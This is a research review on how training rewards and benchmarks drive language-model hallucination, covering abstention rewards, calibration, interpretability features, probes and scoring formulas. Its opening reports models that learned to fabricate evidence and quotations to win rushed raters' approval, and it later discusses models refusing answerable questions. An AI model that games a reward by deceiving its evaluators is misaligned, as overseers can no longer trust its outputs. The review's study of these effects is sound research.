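The outputs became hardly more correct, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. According to the raters, the trained models picked out or invented evidence for wrong answers and made consistent but untruthful arguments. The reward encouraged false statements such as invented quotations.

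The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes. Even before training, the raters did only slightly better than a coin toss on them. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the people supplying or checking the reward are rushed. It also measures the raters' confidence in the model, which is different from the probability the model assigns to its answer.

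Length can serve the same purpose. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained with a reward learned from Stack Exchange votes wrote longer, lower-quality answers. A ceiling on the preference loss, like the one Huang and colleagues tested, would limit how far such a bias can shift a model but wouldn't change the direction of the shift.

### Why a correctness reward favors guessing

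An outcome reward avoids these biases because it doesn't depend on style. But if it gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing scores higher on average than saying "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, on 100 questions where a model has a 10% chance of guessing each answer, a model that always guesses gets 10 points and makes 90 false statements on average, while a model that always declines gets 0 points.

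Group relative policy optimisation has the same effect. It weights each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose the model declines to answer in four of eight attempts and guesses in the other four, and each guess has a 10% chance of being right.

In about two-thirds of such groups of four guesses and four refusals, all the guesses are wrong, so every reward is zero and the model doesn't change. In most of the rest, exactly one guess is right. That guess gets a weight of +2.65, and the other seven attempts get −0.38 each. The weights total +1.5 for the four guesses and −1.5 for the four refusals. Refusals never get a higher total than guesses, so over many questions the model learns to stop refusing.

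### Questions with no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this prediction with competition mathematics problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a condition. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem specified that the numbers started with 1. Without that condition, the problem has no single answer, but a model trained with an ordinary outcome reward assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered that the erased number was 37.

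The researchers trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 solvable problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On a set of unanswerable word problems, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 30% of the time before training and 8% after. After training, all four models declined less often on all three unanswerable sets, and none declined more than 16% of the time on any set.

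Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for declining to answer them. The three larger models declined 73–90% of the altered competition problems. The smallest model still declined only 1%, and it did not learn to decline until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by 5 points or less, though it fell by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

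The trained models also declined to answer unanswerable questions outside mathematics, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on these rose from 1% to 94%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. However, all their solvable test problems were mathematical, so the results don't show whether the model would also decline factual questions it could answer.

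An unanswerable problem also differs from a question about a fact the model hasn't learned. Reading the prompt is enough to see that the blackboard problem lacks a condition, but reading a question about the schoolteacher's birthday doesn't reveal whether the model has stored the date. The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary outcome reward discourages declining to answer, but weaker evidence about how often this leads to false statements of fact.

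### False claims on the way to a right answer

An outcome reward can also strengthen false claims in the reasoning before the answer, because when the final answer is right, the update makes the whole attempt more likely. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a model that correctly answers "Mount Everest" after reasoning that the mountain is in Arizona and 3,000 meters tall. The model retracts both claims before it answers, but the update still makes them more likely.

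The experiments tested six open models, four from the Qwen3 family and two from the Olmo family, on two kinds of knowledge. The QuALITY experiments trained base models on a collection of articles and short books, then on questions about those texts. The TriviaQA experiments started from the released chat models. Each model trained on 3,609 questions with an outcome reward and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

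The researchers picked one correct attempt at each training question that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and GPT-4.1-mini looked for a false claim in that attempt's reasoning. It checked claims against the original text for QuALITY and against web sources for TriviaQA. Depending on the model and dataset, 25% to 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false claim.

The researchers then turned each false claim into a multiple-choice question, such as where Mount Everest is, with the false claim and three other wrong answers as the options. They put these questions to copies of the model saved at eight points during training. The memorization score for a claim $h$ that appeared at step $p$ is

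$$m(h) = \text{average recall after step } p \;-\; \text{recall just before step } p$$

If the model chose the false claims 30% of the time before the update and 35% on average afterwards, the score would be 5 points. As a control, the researchers scored false claims from the models' answers to questions never used for training.

| Model | QuALITY: trained | QuALITY: control | TriviaQA: trained | TriviaQA: control |
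|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.85 | 0.89 | 3.19 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.14 | 0.24 | 3.71 | −0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.52 | 0.58 | 3.56 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.44 | 0.56 | 3.77 | −0.23 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 5.11 | −0.02 | 4.24 | 0.66 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.88 | 0.55 | 5.58 | 0.14 |

On average, recall of the false claims rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 points for the controls. The controls rule out a general change in the model, such as a tendency to give more probability to outputs that were already likely. But the controls come from different questions, so the difference includes any other effect of training on a question as well as the effect of the reward.

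On TriviaQA, models retained claims they had retracted nearly as strongly as other claims. The scores differed by 0.08 points on average and never by more than 0.18. The update gives every token in an attempt the same weight, so a later correction doesn't change how it treats the original claim. Backtracking is useful in mathematics because it lets a model abandon a bad line of reasoning, but on questions of fact it also gives the model practice in making false statements.

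Harder questions had a stronger effect, probably because of how correct attempts are weighted. A correct attempt gets a weight of +2.65 if it is the only one of eight that is right, but +0.38 if seven are right. A false claim in the only correct attempt is therefore reinforced about seven times as much as it would be if seven were right.

Recall of the false claims stayed roughly the same after a second pass through the training questions. Adding a small penalty for drift reduced the average score on QuALITY by only 0.52 points.

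In another test, Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above", which was then the correct choice. After the update, the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often on average, and Qwen3-30B-A3B chose it 17.64 points less often on QuALITY. The control claims showed no consistent change. So rewarding an attempt that contains a falsehood also makes the model less likely to reject that falsehood later.

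Recall here measures how often a model chooses the false claim from a short list, not how often it makes false statements in its own words. A model might never mention Arizona unless it saw Arizona among the options. As a closer test, the researchers measured the probability of each false claim given the original question. It rose sharply after the update and stayed high, while the control claims showed no comparable rise. This still doesn't measure how many errors would reach users. Over two passes, accuracy on held-out questions rose by 3.2 points on TriviaQA and 8.9 on QuALITY, so the training improved answers overall while making some false claims more probable.

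### Paying for honest confidence

Developers could keep the outcome reward but add a term for stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, with the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward works out as

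$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model earns the highest average reward when it picks the answer with the highest chance $p$ of being right and states that chance as its confidence, $q = p$. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10% confidence, and −0.80 if it claims to be certain.

Not every way of scoring confidence would work. If the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, even if the model reported 50% confidence. An answer that is certainly wrong would earn 0 if the model reported zero confidence, so the model could earn more by giving the wrong answer.

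Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

| Model | Similar questions: accuracy | Calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error |
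|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with a confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

For the model trained with the ordinary reward, accuracy and calibration error add up to about 1 in both tests, so it must have claimed near-certainty for almost every answer, although its reward had never depended on stated confidence. The base model was also very overconfident, with an average stated confidence of roughly 93%, and ordinary training raised that slightly. Calibration error fell on similar questions because the model got more of them right, and rose elsewhere because confidence increased while accuracy hardly changed.

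The confidence term lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on the similar questions and did not change it on the others. With the term, the model stated higher confidence for a right answer than for a wrong one 69% of the time on the similar questions, compared with 50% under the ordinary reward. But the model still answered every question, and about 38% of its answers to the similar questions were wrong. This reward helps a user see which answers to doubt, but it doesn't reduce the number of false ones.

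### Paying for "I don't know"

To reduce false answers directly, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right earns $2p - 1$ on average, or −0.8 when $p$ is 10%, so declining earns more whenever $p$ is below 50%.

The change reverses the training step in the earlier example of four refusals and four guesses. If all the guesses are wrong, each refusal gets a weight of +1 and each guess gets −1, whereas the model would have learned nothing from the ordinary reward. If one guess is right, each refusal still gets +0.38. Refusing becomes more likely whenever wrong answers in a group outnumber right ones.

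Wei and colleagues trained chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on one set of factual questions, then tested them on new questions from that set and on three other sets. The table shows averages over the four sets when the models had no access to documents. "Labeled refusals" means supervised fine-tuning with "I don't know" as the answer to any question that the model got wrong in all 256 attempts.

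| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Llama: declined | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the chat model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with labeled refusals | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Ordinary outcome reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
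| Outcome reward that penalizes errors | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The models in the last two rows had the same pre-training, the same earlier post-training and the same questions. The only difference was how much reward they got for declining to answer relative to answering wrongly, and this changed the share of false answers by 43 percentage points for Llama and 58 for Qwen. This is strong evidence that the reward determines how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't know the correct one.

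The experiment is weaker evidence that outcome rewards cause most false answers. The Llama chat model was already wrong on 53% of the questions, and the ordinary reward added about 10 points. With the penalty, the models declined many questions they would otherwise have got wrong, but they also gave fewer correct answers than under the ordinary reward, by 5.7 points for Llama and 10 for Qwen. About 60% of the answers each model did give were right, compared with 37% for Llama and 29% for Qwen under the ordinary reward.

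To learn this, the model must have had some information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong. Rewards seem to help the model use that information better than labels do. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in training, a model fine-tuned with labeled refusals declined to answer 91% of the problems and got 2.4% right. The model trained with the penalty declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than the original chat model. Wei and colleagues also tried giving a reward of +1 for declining the questions that the model had failed 256 times. This didn't help, perhaps because what the model can answer changes during training while the labels stay the same.

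Changing the reward for declining changes how often a model makes errors and how often it declines. If declining earns $a$, answering is worthwhile only when $p$ is above $(1+a)/2$. The researchers tried three values of $a$ with Llama on questions that came with retrieved documents.

| Reward for declining | Chance of being right needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
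| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Each step reduced both false and correct answers, as the formula predicts. Moving from 0 to +0.5 was a poor trade here, because it reduced correct answers by 6.1 points and errors by only 3.6. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for declining can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

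The right penalty for a wrong answer, $\lambda$, depends on how the model will be used. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points and declining earns nothing, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A medical service that requires 90% certainty would need $\lambda = 9$, and a quiz game might use $\lambda = 0$. Some developers train a separate model for each value, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a method for controlling the confidence target more finely.

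Other successors adjust the reward to the question. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses the model's other attempts at a question to estimate whether its accuracy on that question is below a threshold, and sets the reward for declining to answer based on that estimate. In tests with retrieved documents, this reduced average calibration error by 30.8% across two models and three datasets. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model on unanswerable questions and also rewards it for explaining what information is missing.

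Penalizing errors may leave a model stuck declining too many questions. If it declines in all eight attempts at a question, all eight rewards are equal, so it gets no signal that it could have answered. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) describes a collapse of this kind and proposes a fix. Even when training goes well, a model that declines gives up some correct answers, which lowers its score on tests that count only accuracy.

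## Signals of knowing and not knowing inside models

A model that learns from rewards when to decline needs some information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. If pre-training already supplies this information, a chat model that gives a false date may be failing to use it. If not, post-training has to supply it and also teach the model to act on it. Researchers have looked for this information by asking models to assess themselves and by measuring hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

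### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". They took the probability of "(A)" as the model's estimate that its answer was right. Without worked examples in the prompt, this estimate was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. These models had no post-training, so pre-training alone had given them some ability to recognize their own errors.

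The researchers also tested whether a model could predict its success before answering. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, added a small extra output to the network, and trained the whole model to predict the share of correct answers. The table shows how often the largest model gave a higher score to a question it could usually answer than to one it usually couldn't. Random scoring would give 50%.

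| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and programming |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86% | 87% |
| Arithmetic | 93% | 99% |
| Completing a story | 61% | 85% |
| Writing Python functions | 69% | 88% |
| School mathematics problems | 62% | 75% |

Training on trivia helped with every other kind of question, but often only a little. The scores were poorly calibrated on new tasks, and mostly too low.

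A model could do well on this test by learning which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with 12 billion parameters and different pre-training text on trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average score was 46% on questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the other got right. The second model's averages were 48% and 41%. The scores therefore contained some information about each model's own knowledge, but the differences were only five and seven points.

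The same researchers briefly tested chat models trained on human preferences and found them very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. Like the later *BaseCal* results, this suggests that preference training had distorted the probabilities without erasing the information in them.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A hidden state is hard to interpret because each of its numbers usually plays a part in many unrelated computations. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, separated these computations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state $x$ as the sum of a few directions from a long list:

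$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, $a_j$ measures how strongly that direction is present, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimizes the squared difference between the two sides, plus a penalty for every $a_j$ that isn't zero. The penalty makes the autoencoder use few directions for each state. Many of the directions it learns correspond to something a person can name, and such a direction is often called a feature.

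The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2, an open model from Google, complete statements about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They then recorded which features were active on the last token of each name.

For example, a feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 85 points as a sign of a known name. To find features that worked for all four kinds of name, the researchers ranked them by their lowest score across the four. They also dropped features active on more than 2% of ordinary tokens.

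The features that best separated familiar from unfamiliar names were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model running on pre-training text, so the distinction existed before chat training.

The team then changed the same directions in the chat model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction to the hidden state made the smaller, 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model decline almost every time. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one case it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. Refusals fell sharply when the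 researchers altered the model's parameters so that no layer could write to the "unknown" direction.

The simplest explanation is that pre-training produced the signal for unfamiliar names and post-training linked it to refusal. That would fit the fine-tuning experiments by Kang and colleagues, in which models learned to decline unfamiliar questions. Removing the direction provides stronger evidence than adding it, because the added directions were about twice as large as the hidden state, far outside the model's normal range. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

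The two directions also affected how the model retrieved facts. Some attention heads in later layers, which copy facts from a name to the end of the question, attended less to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names. Dang and colleagues later found a similar drop in attention in models fine-tuned on unknown facts.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a sign of error when a chat model answered instead of declining. One feature in an earlier Gemma chat model separated right answers from wrong ones 73% of the time. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". The autoencoder for this test was trained on the chat model, so the result doesn't show which training stage produced the feature.

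### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model, replacing its feed-forward layers with 30 million interpretable features. They traced which features in this copy led to the first token of a reply, then tested their findings by strengthening or weakening those features in the original model.

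When the researchers gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked about his sport in a conversation, it replied with an apology that it could find no record of such a sports figure. Features that respond to conversations in general activated a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened that activation. Declining therefore seems to be Haiku's default in a conversation.

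When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

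The default can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers reconstructed the error as follows:

1. The conversation activated the "can't answer" features, as usual.
2. Karpathy's name activated several "known answer" and "known name" features, though less strongly than Jordan's had.
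3. Those features weakened the "can't answer" group enough for the model to give an answer.
4. The model associated Karpathy with deep learning, which made a famous paper in that field a plausible guess.

When the researchers greatly weakened the "known answer" features, the "can't answer" features became active again, and Haiku eventually declined to answer. They also asked for a paper by one of their own team, Josh Batson, who is less famous. Haiku declined at first, but it invented an answer when they strengthened the "known answer" features.

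Recognizing a person's name is only indirect evidence that a model has learned a particular fact about them. On this account, Haiku should decline to give the village schoolteacher's birthday but might invent one for a minor public figure. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors on PopQA were most common for moderately popular subjects, perhaps for the same reason, although they tested other models and didn't look for these features.

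The account suggests that post-training added the default refusal, since features for conversations trigger it. The comparison behind this is imperfect because the "Pickleball" reply came from the finished model without its chat format, not from the base model. In related work on refusals of harmful requests, Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in feature dictionaries trained only on pre-training text, which suggests that fine-tuning connects concepts from pre-training to a new response.

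The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they present are successes. The changes that altered Haiku's replies were also large compared with the features' normal activity. Contrary to the account, strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan. A similar change had been enough to make the small Gemma model decline a question about a famous player. The difference could come from the models or the methods, but either way the features explain only part of why Haiku declines.

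### Reading errors from hidden states

Another approach is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a hidden state whether an answer is right. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested probes on base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, a probe on these tokens ranked a right answer from the Mistral chat model above a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 75% for the best measure based on token probabilities. For Llama, the figures were 83% and 79%.

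The researchers then sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. For each pattern, they trained a probe to distinguish it from the others. The table shows how often each probe ranked a question with its pattern above one with a different pattern.

| Pattern of answers | Mistral, base | Mistral, chat | Llama 3, base | Llama 3, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
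| Right at least half the time | 88% | 82% | 86% | 81% |
| The same wrong answer at least half the time | 59% | 67% | 59% | 64% |
| More than ten different answers | 90% | 84% | 89% | 89% |

Probes could easily detect when a model was guessing among many answers, as it might for the schoolteacher's birthday. They were much worse at detecting a wrong answer that the model kept repeating, the kind of error most likely to have a high answer probability. The pattern was similar in base and chat models, so these results give no sign that post-training created or removed the signal. Each model had its own set of consistent errors, so the small differences between versions are hard to interpret.

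The probe could also choose the best of 30 answers. For some kinds of questions that the Mistral chat model usually got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. The hidden states therefore helped identify right answers that the model rarely gave. But a probe can't help if none of the 30 answers is right, and it needs training on answers already marked as right or wrong.

Other experiments raise doubts about what probes measure. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. The probes rarely did better than the token probabilities, except when the training and test datasets required similar skills. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) improved probes for Qwen3 models in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* but still had difficulty transferring them between very different datasets.

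*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports much higher scores, between 90% and 100%, for three chat models. The tests used unseen examples from the same benchmarks the probes were trained on, so a probe could have learned patterns in a benchmark's wording.

A probe may also work without access to the model that made the error. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used one model's hidden states to detect when other models made statements that a source text didn't support. These were faithfulness errors, which a second model can check against the source, so the result may not extend to facts recalled from memory. But it shows that a probe's success doesn't prove that the model that wrote the statement had an internal sign of its error.

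*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tests whether a model's hidden states help predict if its answer will be correct, beyond what the question already reveals. The test had 784 questions, including obscure ones about facts that were probably in the training text. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe of the hidden states predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best classifier based on features of the question, such as its wording, subject and expected difficulty. On the obscure questions alone, the probe did 2.5 points worse. Both differences were within the normal variation between test runs.

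Llama 3.2 3B was an exception. Its hidden states added 21 to 25 points on PopQA and TriviaQA. When a probe trained on one dataset was tested on another, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the most common outcome, while probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of theirs.

Kazei suggests that post-training may explain the difference. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had answered confidently but incorrectly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no equivalent stage. However, Google also trained Gemma 2 on data meant to reduce hallucinations by encouraging refusals, according to its report on the model, which Ferrando and colleagues quote. The models also differ in pre-training, and Qwen3-1.7B graded all the answers, including Llama's. Testing the base version of Llama 3.2 3B in the same way would show whether the signal was there before post-training.

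### Signals that don't change the answer

Even when a probe can read a signal, the model may not use it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this gap in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that left out the information needed. Just before each reply, the researchers measured

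$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

where $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is the highest score of any token that typically begins an admission of ignorance, and $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest score of any other token. In one unanswerable case, $\Delta$ was 3.25, which made the leading answer token about 26 times as likely as the leading token for abstaining.

The margin $\Delta$ was higher for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one 81% of the time, so the models distinguished the two kinds. But the margin still favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions and declining on 32% of the answerable ones.

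To find which parts of a network determine the margin, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on every attention head and feed-forward layer. They trained the gates to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Typically, about 5% of the parts mattered. Evidence for answering built up through roughly the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually declined. The parts that favored abstaining acted mostly after that, near the late layers where Huang and colleagues saw confidence rise sharply.

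The researchers conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because the signal to abstain comes late and is often too weak. When they amplified the parts of the model behind that signal up to threefold, answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but refusals of answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%.

A small network trained to read the important parts separately chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins, and reduced needless refusals to 12.7%. A similar network that read randomly chosen parts was right only 69.4% of the time. The models' final scores therefore lose some of the useful information in the separate parts.

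Removing the parts that supposedly favor answering made the models answer more often, which complicates the idea that answering and abstaining compete. The removal changed 31.7% of decisions from declining to answering and 3.4% from answering to declining. These parts seem to also help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a question about a birthday that the model never learned. It also tested only chat models, so it can't show which training stage produced the pattern.

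A model's claims about what it knows can also be inconsistent with its answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal but said it did not know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?" In another example, a model declined a direct question but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma 2 leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name. Adding the "unknown" direction to questions about known names only partly shifted the reply towards "no".

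Kazei also tested whether changing a hidden state can make a model decline to answer. On Qwen3-1.7B, pushing the state towards refusal could make every reply begin like a refusal, but only about a third of the replies went on to decline, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without changing its hidden state, produced refusals at the same rate. Pushing the state the other way turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers intact. Pushing the state thus seems to control how a reply begins but to have little effect on what the model has stored.

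This model declined 147 questions, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly all questions about such events named a year. It declined none of the 296 questions about earlier facts, even though it got 156 of them wrong, so missing knowledge wasn't what made it decline.

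## Factual errors in deployed chatbots and the tests that score them

Tests of factual knowledge usually sort a chatbot's answers into right, wrong and declined. A published "hallucination rate" reduces these counts to one number. The formula used determines whether declining more often makes a chatbot look better or worse, and changing it can reverse the ranking of two chatbots.

### Three ways to count errors

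SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, uses this three-way grading. OpenAI released it in October 2024 with the announcement *Introducing SimpleQA*. According to the accompanying paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), an ideal model answers as many questions correctly as it can and doesn't attempt the ones it isn't confident about.

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a chatbot answers correctly, and the error share is the share it answers wrongly. A third measure divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that the chatbot either answered wrongly or declined to answer. The table shows all three measures for two invented chatbots on 100 questions.

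| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 70, 24, 6 | 30, 35, 35 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 30% |
| Errors as a share of all questions | 24% | 35% |
| Errors as a share of questions not answered correctly | 80% | 50% |

Chatbot A can answer more questions correctly and makes fewer false statements than chatbot B, but it does worse on the last measure because it declined only 6 of the 30 questions it couldn't answer correctly, while B declined 35 of its 70.

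The last measure is meant to capture what a chatbot does when it doesn't know the answer, but it also depends on how much the chatbot knows. Suppose B learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline and otherwise stays the same. It now answers 50 questions correctly and 35 incorrectly, and declines 15. Its rate rises from 50% to 70%, even though it makes no new false statements.

A program that declines every question gets a perfect 0%. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, keeps a list of these rates, and in September 2026 the lowest was 1%, from a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model may more easily identify which questions it can't answer. If it has learned no Māori, it can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to work out whether it has learned enough to answer.

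### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Declining to answer is never the best choice on a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The ordinary outcome reward has the same flaw. Kalai and colleagues prove this for such tests by assuming that the list of plausible answers is finite and that at least one of them is right. The chances that each answer is right then add up to at least one, so some answer has a chance above zero, and giving it earns more on average than declining.

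This holds however a developer trained the model. It also holds for a chatbot with a search tool, since guessing still improves its expected score when the search finds nothing. But the proof concerns the best strategy for a test, and it doesn't show that tests cause errors. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations don't cause hallucinations directly. They claim that developers build models to do well on prominent leaderboards, where a model looks worse if it declines to answer more often. Training experiments have shown that models learn to guess when the reward has this form, but there is little evidence on how far leaderboards influence the rewards that companies choose.

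### A stated penalty for errors

Some exams for people deduct marks for wrong answers, or once did, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want tests of language models to do the same and to say so in the question. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level $t$, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its average score is

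$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model should answer when its confidence is above the stated level and decline when it is below. The penalty is 1 point for $t = 0.5$, 3 points for $t = 0.75$ and 9 points for $t = 0.9$. The preprint gives 2 points for $t = 0.75$, which is a misprint, because a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.

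Many earlier tests of hallucination penalized errors without stating the penalty in the prompt. The higher the hidden penalty, the more such a test favors cautious models over bold ones, and developers have no obvious way to agree on the right value. When the prompt states the penalty, one model can score best at every level by declining to answer more often as $t$ rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. A tester can check it by comparing the model's right and wrong answers at several values of $t$, without asking for a confidence figure. If a model follows the rule and estimates its own accuracy well, more than 90% of the answers it gives at $t = 0.9$ should be right.

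The scheme still has only three categories. It penalizes a date that is one day off as much as one that is off by a century, and it has no rule for scoring a hedged answer or one that leaves out a doubtful detail. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that three categories are better than two.

### Ten influential benchmarks

To find out how common accuracy-only grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that feature in well-known leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know":

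- the question sets GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BBH and Humanity's Last Exam
- the mathematics sets Omni-MATH and MATH
- SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software
- IFEval, which tests whether it follows instructions

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. But its grading guide gives 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors and 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a hallucination. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept a long wrong answer as correct, which slightly increases the reward for bluffing.

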